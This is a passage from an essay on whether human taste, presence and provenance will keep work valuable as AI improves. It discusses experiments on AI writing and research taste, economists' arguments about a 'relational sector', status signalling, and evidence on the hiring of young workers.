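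The average combines readers who defined "kitsch" differently. Each reader first chose one of four definitions. Those who took it to mean emotionally charged writing, such as sentimental or manipulative stories, found the AI story kitschier in 85.1% of ratings. Those who took it to mean bad art did so in only 31.8%.

Whether GPT-4o showed good taste depends on which magazine is buying the stories. One that wants to please as many readers as possible should have run the AI stories, and would have lost readers by rejecting them as kitsch. A literary magazine might reasonably have rejected them. Ten pairs of stories from a 2024 model can't show that AI will always produce kitsch, so Klinge and colleagues go too far when they suggest that removing humans entirely from the creative process will always lead to it.

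An earlier experiment had already found a way around some of the problem. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had writers trained in creative writing master's (MFA) programs compete with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write excerpts of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 blind judgments of style and quality.

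At first the models worked only from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. An odds ratio above 1 favors AI, and one below 1 favors the human writers.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI, odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI, odds ratio | Fine-tuned AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained, match to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
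| MFA-trained, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, match to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General, writing quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

In the first round, the MFA-trained expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, while general readers thought the AI wrote better. The experts also agreed with one another far more about writing quality, scoring 0.41 to the general readers' 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. But after fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI's writing too, though only by 58 to 42.

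Fine-tuned ChatGPT did about equally well whether an author had written a lot or a little, which is evidence that a limited body of work can teach a model much about taste. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would charge for a novel-length manuscript. That figure excludes the cost of turning the raw output into a novel.

This is probably the best evidence that AI can produce writing that satisfies expert taste, at least in short passages. It is weaker evidence that AI can choose what to write, because the researchers picked the authors to imitate and gave detailed instructions about content. Those authors had also spent careers developing the styles the model copied.

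### Research taste

Drago expects choosing the aim to remain a human task the longest, because it is hard to train a model to do it. Unlike a coding problem, the question "which company should I create" has no correct answer. To get feedback, a developer might have to let a model found companies and wait years to see which succeed. The model would also need practice at betting on ideas that will probably fail, because good ideas tend to look impossible until they work. Drago wrote this in early 2025 and was unsure of it, ending with the thought that OpenAI's next model might have better taste than everyone.

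Science is a good place to test his argument because research taste eventually leaves a public record. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as that record. From 2.1 million papers published through 2024, they built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with many more citations than the other. They trained a model to pick the more cited paper using the titles, abstracts and dates. Training raised its accuracy on 1,000 test pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, later than any in the training data, its accuracy was 83.1%.

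They then used this judge to train a second model to propose research. The model wrote several ideas for following up a paper, and the judge compared each idea with all the others. Each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The trained model's ideas did better than the untrained model's in evaluations of potential impact. This is much weaker evidence than the citation result, because the evaluations didn't depend on anyone carrying out the ideas.

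Citations also tend to go to fashionable topics and methods that many people can use. A model could score well by learning that papers on training algorithms get more attention than papers on making datasets, and the judge's reasoning in the example that Tong and colleagues print follows much the same pattern. Research taste matters most in a young field that nobody cites yet. By October, researchers were already trying to capture the taste of particular scientists, as in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026).

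Models do much worse when the standard is expert opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while other researchers agreed with them on an estimated 77%. Almost all the models, including some that do very well on other tests, scored within the range that guessing could explain. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

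The researchers weren't that impressive either, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. The 77% comes after discussion, and only for pairs where they felt confident and saw a large difference in quality. If experts barely agree, there is less for a model to learn and less reason to pay extra for any one expert's opinion. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. Fable 5 already scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

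AI companies have handed a good deal of their research over to AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Leading a project can mean running it well toward a goal that someone else set, so the figure is better evidence of production than of research taste.

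The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November divided the work between human and AI much as freestyle chess did in 2013. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who released the proof, described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mathematicians had wanted a proof since 1859, so the project required taste in choosing an approach but no special taste in choosing the problem. Alpöge seems to have contributed a lot to the approach early on and less as the work progressed.

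### When judging is cheap as well

If models can judge, taste may stop being the bottleneck in many kinds of work. Hill's example is Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026 to make fast, cheap decisions such as scoring, ranking and checking. Jev is named after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist known for observing that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it.

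The same could happen with judging. Suppose a company's editors review 100 of its 1,000 documents each month. A cheap AI judge could check all 1,000. If it refers 15% of them to the editors, they have 150 to read, but if it refers 5%, they have only 50. Hill treats the increase as a hypothesis that could fail for several reasons, for example if the extra checks aren't worth much.

He also separates applying a standard from choosing it. A model can check whether a proposal meets a list of criteria, but that doesn't show that the list covers what the company should care about, and a bad criterion does more damage when a machine applies it to everything. That leaves work for people who know what they want, and Surge plans to keep experts involved for a similar reason. But Hill doesn't assume that people will keep all of this work, because automated systems may set or adapt some of the criteria.

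## The case that human presence and origin, not taste, will support jobs

Some human work might survive even if machines can match it, because buyers want a person to do it. Alex Imas, a behavioral economist at the University of Chicago, published a detailed argument for this in April 2026. A month later, The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had just made him its director of "AGI Economics", the economics of AI that can do most human work.

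Imas opens *What will be scarce?* with Starbucks, which spent years automating its cafes, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Coffee is easy to make by machine, so he thinks customers were also paying for something else. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value depends partly on the human who provides them. Nurses, teachers, waiters, live performers and tailors work in it. Many need good judgment, but a parent who wants a human teacher isn't necessarily looking for better taste than a machine has.

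### From cheap goods to human services

Imas cites farming as a precedent. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines made food cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the money they saved on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas expects AI to lower the price of everything a machine can make, which would raise real incomes, and he expects people to spend the gain on the things they want more of as they get richer.

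Income elasticity measures that last step. It is the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1%. If it is above 1, the item takes up a growing share of the budget as income rises. Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $5,000 of it on restaurants, lessons and concerts, with an elasticity of 1.5. If its income doubles, it will spend about $14,100 on them, and their share of its income will rise from 10% to 14%.

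Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, works in the same direction. A haircut takes about as long as it did fifty years ago, while a factory worker produces far more per hour. Factories can therefore pay more, so salons have to raise wages to keep their staff, and haircuts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Imas welcomes this because spending and jobs grow in the sector that resists automation. But he gives it a smaller role than rising incomes, citing an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that income growth accounts for over 75% of past shifts between sectors.

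Baumol's mechanism also requires factories to compete with salons for workers. If AI runs the factories, salons no longer have to match factory wages. Hairdressers' pay then depends on how much customers want a person to cut their hair and how many other people are willing to do the job.

Rich households' spending roughly fits Imas's argument. In a 2022 US survey, the top fifth of households by income spent 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was higher for eating out, entertainment and education. By Imas's count, relational work already employs nearly 50 million Americans.

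### Experiments on exclusivity

Imas also has to explain why people won't get their fill of human services as they do of food. He draws on the literary scholar René Girard, who argued that people want things because other people want them. A desire to have what others lack is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison.

*Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) tested this in four experiments. In the first, participants stated the most they would pay for a custom T-shirt. When the experimenter announced that a random subset of people could not buy one, those who still could offered nearly 50% more. In an auction for the same shirt, the experimenter randomly excluded two people from a group of six. The remaining four bid nearly 60% more on average than bidders in a full group of six, despite facing less competition. The effect largely disappeared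 when bidders knew that the excluded people wanted the shirt less than they did.

In the last experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for an art print both if everyone could buy it and if only a random 60 could. The median offer was 50% higher in the second case. Imas writes in his essay that willingness to pay "roughly doubled", which is well above the increases the published paper highlights.

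These results show that people value exclusivity, but a company could get the same effect by selling machine-made shirts in small numbers. In newer work that makes the link to AI, Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints with different descriptions of AI's part in making them. Being the only copy rather than one of many raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-generated print by 21%. Imas thinks buyers assume that a machine could always make another, whatever the seller promises.

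That helps Imas's case for art more than for nursing or teaching, which employ far more people. Few patients value a nurse more because other patients can't have one. For those jobs he relies on a separate claim, that a person's warmth and attention are part of the service, and these experiments didn't test it.

### Will people keep choosing human work?

The economist Philip Trammell takes the general idea seriously but expects it to fail in the long run. His essay, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), starts with a model in which people get satisfaction u from machine-made goods K and human work L:

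u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

Suppose machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1. Prices are proportional to the value of one more unit, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human work, where K and L are the amounts of each per person. Hold human work at one unit per person. With one unit of machine-made goods each, people spend 9% of their money on human work. With five units they spend 52%, and with ten they spend 99%. At ten units they could live well without human work, but they spend almost all their money on it because one more machine-made good is worth almost nothing to them.

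Trammell doubts that this will happen, because the model's machines only make more of the goods that already exist. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same model to predict that singers would earn nearly all income, since nobody wants endless horses, cheese and yurts. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and they still spend almost nothing on singers. Likewise, original Coca-Cola fell from over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20% today as companies invented other sodas. Human performances also take time to enjoy, and spending that time means giving up more as the alternatives improve. Wages in the whole US arts, entertainment and recreation sector are less than 0.6% of GDP.

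Imas concedes part of this, writing that labor's share of national income "may well shrink". He claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of a rich economy, and he is more worried about poorer countries that make commodities for rich ones. The two positions are partly compatible, since wages can rise while labor's share falls if national income grows fast enough, though the owners of the machines would then collect most of that income.

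Trammell and Imas disagree more about why people still do the work of cutting hair, nursing and teaching. Trammell thinks the main reason is that human hands and minds have been far more capable than any alternative, an advantage that good enough robots would remove. Imas thinks people will still want a human even then. Nobody knows how many patients would pay extra for a human nurse if a robot did the job equally well.

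### Being wanted and being well paid

In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, looks at jobs that machines could have taken long ago. His main example is the player piano, invented in 1895, which plays music from a roll of paper. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, and over 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850. Chili's introduced tablets for ordering and paying in 2013, yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. Ozimek conjectures that people buy more of the human touch as they earn more, but he said in the group's podcast about the essay, *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), that this is hard to quantify.

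A reader replied that the US population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times. That leaves about half as many musicians per person. Ozimek acknowledges that recorded sound eliminated the job of accompanying silent films.

Pay is also a problem, because it depends on supply as well as demand. Diners value a friendly waiter, but millions of people can be one, and more would apply if AI took their office jobs. Imas responds to the worry that not everyone can be an artist by saying, "You don't need to be Picasso." That is reassuring about the number of jobs but less so about wages, because work that almost anyone can do seldom pays well. Ozimek favors a wage subsidy in case the new jobs pay less than workers would like.

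### When readers can't tell

A work's provenance, meaning who made it and how, can raise its price only if buyers know it. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, expects high-quality AI art to make human art more valuable because of its provenance. But Cowen told Sana that while people don't want to hear an AI podcast, "when it's writing, they don't know". He thinks anger at authors who admit to using AI will pass.

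If readers can't check whether a person wrote a book, dishonest sellers also reduce what honest ones can charge. Suppose a reader would pay $4 extra for a novel by a person, but AI wrote half the novels that publishers sell as human work. The claim of human authorship is worth only $2 to her. A live audience doesn't have this problem, so Cowen's move from writing to talks makes sense. Imas expects "provenance certifiers" to become a job, though certifying a novel would mean watching the author write it or trusting a record of the process.

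Even accurate labels may not preserve the premium for human-made work. Sheena Iyengar's research at Columbia Business School found that people rated art labeled human-made as more creative and valuable only when they saw it alongside art labeled AI-made. If AI becomes the norm and nobody mentions it, the premium could disappear. The underlying paper, *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, also found that the bias against AI persisted when AI had only assisted a human, so artists who disclose using it for small tasks could still see their work rated lower.

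### Taste as a mark of social position

Taste can also matter because people judge others by it. In *Why We Like Things*, Nguyen (2026) describes working at a startup whose chief executive encouraged staff to watch French New Wave films. Colleagues trusted the longest-serving designers, who wore Issey Miyake, as much for their taste as for their work ethic, and people partly credited the company's success to this culture.

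In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu reported a survey of over 1,200 people in France about music, photographs, furniture and food, and found that their preferences followed their education and class. University teachers were more likely to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, and manual workers *The Blue Danube*. Bourdieu argued that people learn such preferences at home and at school but experience them as natural, and that the upper classes use them to recognize one another and keep others out. If he is right, an employer who pays for taste is partly paying for someone who seems like the right sort of person. It's Her Factory's *Aesthetic Taste in the AI era* likewise describes the AI industry's idea of taste as a capacity "to discern, and thus, to lead".

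Chayka suspects that the industry talks about taste for public relations. He calls this "taste-washing", an attempt to make unpopular tools seem humanist. He also argues that algorithmic feeds were weakening people's taste before generative AI arrived. He suggests this as one explanation for a New York Times poll in which nearly half the participants preferred AI passages to ones from well-known literature. A simpler explanation is that the AI passages were good, which would fit the blind experiments with fine-tuned models.

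Nguyen objects that executives treat taste as an indefinable quality that makes someone irreplaceable. She quotes the literary scholar Leif Weatherby, who calls taste "a misnomer" and points out that language models already absorb human judgments of taste. She compares the present with Britain in 1835, when the statesman William Ewart wanted to improve the country's taste so that its manufacturers could compete with the French. A parliamentary committee investigated, and its report led to public design schools and museums such as the V&A. If schools can teach taste, it is unlikely to make anyone irreplaceable.

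AI could spread the outward signs of taste faster than any school, because anyone can now ask it which chair to buy or which director to mention. Once everyone can display a sign, it no longer sets anyone apart, and the T-shirt experiment suggests that people will then pay less for it. Insiders would probably move on to newer signs, or to ones AI can't supply, such as knowing the right people. Their taste might then keep its value, but employers would be paying for membership in a group, which is closer to Cowen's point about networks than to what Graham meant by good design.

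### How many people can live from taste?

Real skill at judging quality may not support many jobs either. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained why a few people in some professions earn most of the money. Customers don't accept several mediocre performers in place of an outstanding one, and a performer can serve a huge audience with little more effort than a small one. Slight differences in talent therefore lead to large differences in income. Rosen had heard that only about 200 comedians worked full time in the United States, perhaps fewer than in the days of vaudeville, although television had given comedy a much larger audience.

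The earlier example of choosing among 100 drafts works the same way. An editor with an accuracy of 0.60 picks drafts that are, on average, 0.075 standard deviations better than those picked by an editor with an accuracy of 0.57. If one standard deviation of quality is worth $1 to each customer, the better editor adds $75 to the value of a product with 1,000 customers and about $750,000 to that of a product with 10 million. The larger company would pay a lot to hire the better editor, but it needs only one editor that good.

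A nurse can look after only a few patients at a time, which limits what she can earn but also means a country needs many nurses. Cheaper production might still spread work that depends on taste more widely, because a small firm that could never afford a designer might now pay for an hour of one's time. Many people could then earn some money from taste, though few would make a living from it.

### Cowen's forecast and the data on young workers

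Cowen doesn't expect most people to make a living from taste, but he doesn't expect mass unemployment either. On EconTalk (2026), he argued that producing and selling more goods creates the income to buy them, so it is hard for AI to succeed while leaving most people worse off. He told Sana that AI will lead to many new projects that need people, especially in energy, care for the elderly and biological experiments. Just testing AI's ideas could take "literally millions of humans", most of them without PhDs.

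Most of these jobs depend on the limits of machines, and Cowen says he is assuming a world without universal humanoid robots. If someone builds them, Imas's argument could still protect jobs in elder care, but not in solar panel installation, because hardly anyone cares whether a human does that work. Cowen told Lichtenberg that Imas is "right about many things".

Cowen forecasts enormous rewards for initiative and many more billionaires. He expects the losers to be upper-middle-class lawyers and consultants who know a lot, work hard and have more or less always followed instructions. In the Sana interview, he describes them going from $2 million a year in Manhattan to $350,000 at an energy company in Houston. On EconTalk he used $1.4 million and $300,000, so the figures are clearly illustrative. Many of these people have the education and polish that Bourdieu associated with good taste,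 but Cowen doesn't expect those advantages to protect them.

Researchers have so far looked more closely at beginners, and the evidence on them is mixed. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in "No Widespread Displacement..." (2026) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

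The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every drop in youth hiring. The American and French figures are consistent with firms giving beginners' tasks to AI and keeping experienced staff to check the results, but other explanations also fit. If firms are doing this, judgment is becoming more valuable at the expense of people who haven't had time to acquire it.

### Learning taste by making things

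Beginners' jobs are also where many people develop taste. Lemmer-Webber (2026) argues in *But where does taste come from?* that it comes from making things, failing, and discovering that you dislike what you thought would be interesting. She says Rick Rubin and Steve Jobs, who seem to be exceptions, were choosing among practitioners who had exceptional taste themselves. In her view, someone who directs a language model is working with "the averages" and has to supply the taste alone.

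She also thinks using AI can dull a person's taste. Her example is a blogger whose essay on taste sounded to many readers as if AI had written it. The blogger reread it, was appalled, and suspected that a year of working with AI text every day had affected the writing. This is one person's guess about their own style, though writers do pick up habits from what they read.

*What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy* (Saharan, Saharan and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same case for design that Fourie made for writing. A designer sketching a layout draws a line, sees that it doesn't work and tries another, and after enough attempts can tell which lines suit which purpose. A designer who gets a finished layout from a model skips most of those decisions.

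Their paper contains no new data but cites two relevant studies from 2024. McGuire and colleagues found that people were less creative when revising an AI draft than when creating the content themselves, but not when they co-created with the AI. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues found that seeing AI output early can make people fixate on the first plausible idea. Both findings are about creative work done with AI and don't establish that using it for years worsens people's judgment.

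Saharan and colleagues also include a character called the Enthusiast, who argues that writing a prompt forces people to work out what they want. Someone who rejects and revises a thousand AI layouts could well learn a lot about layout. A teacher or client who can explain why a choice failed probably helps, and junior jobs used to provide that.

Employers may have little reason to keep paying for junior designers to develop taste. A junior designer whose drafts are worse than AI's could cost money for years, then leave for a competitor once her taste is good. If most firms stop hiring juniors, each saves money at first, but later they all compete for the few experienced designers who remain.
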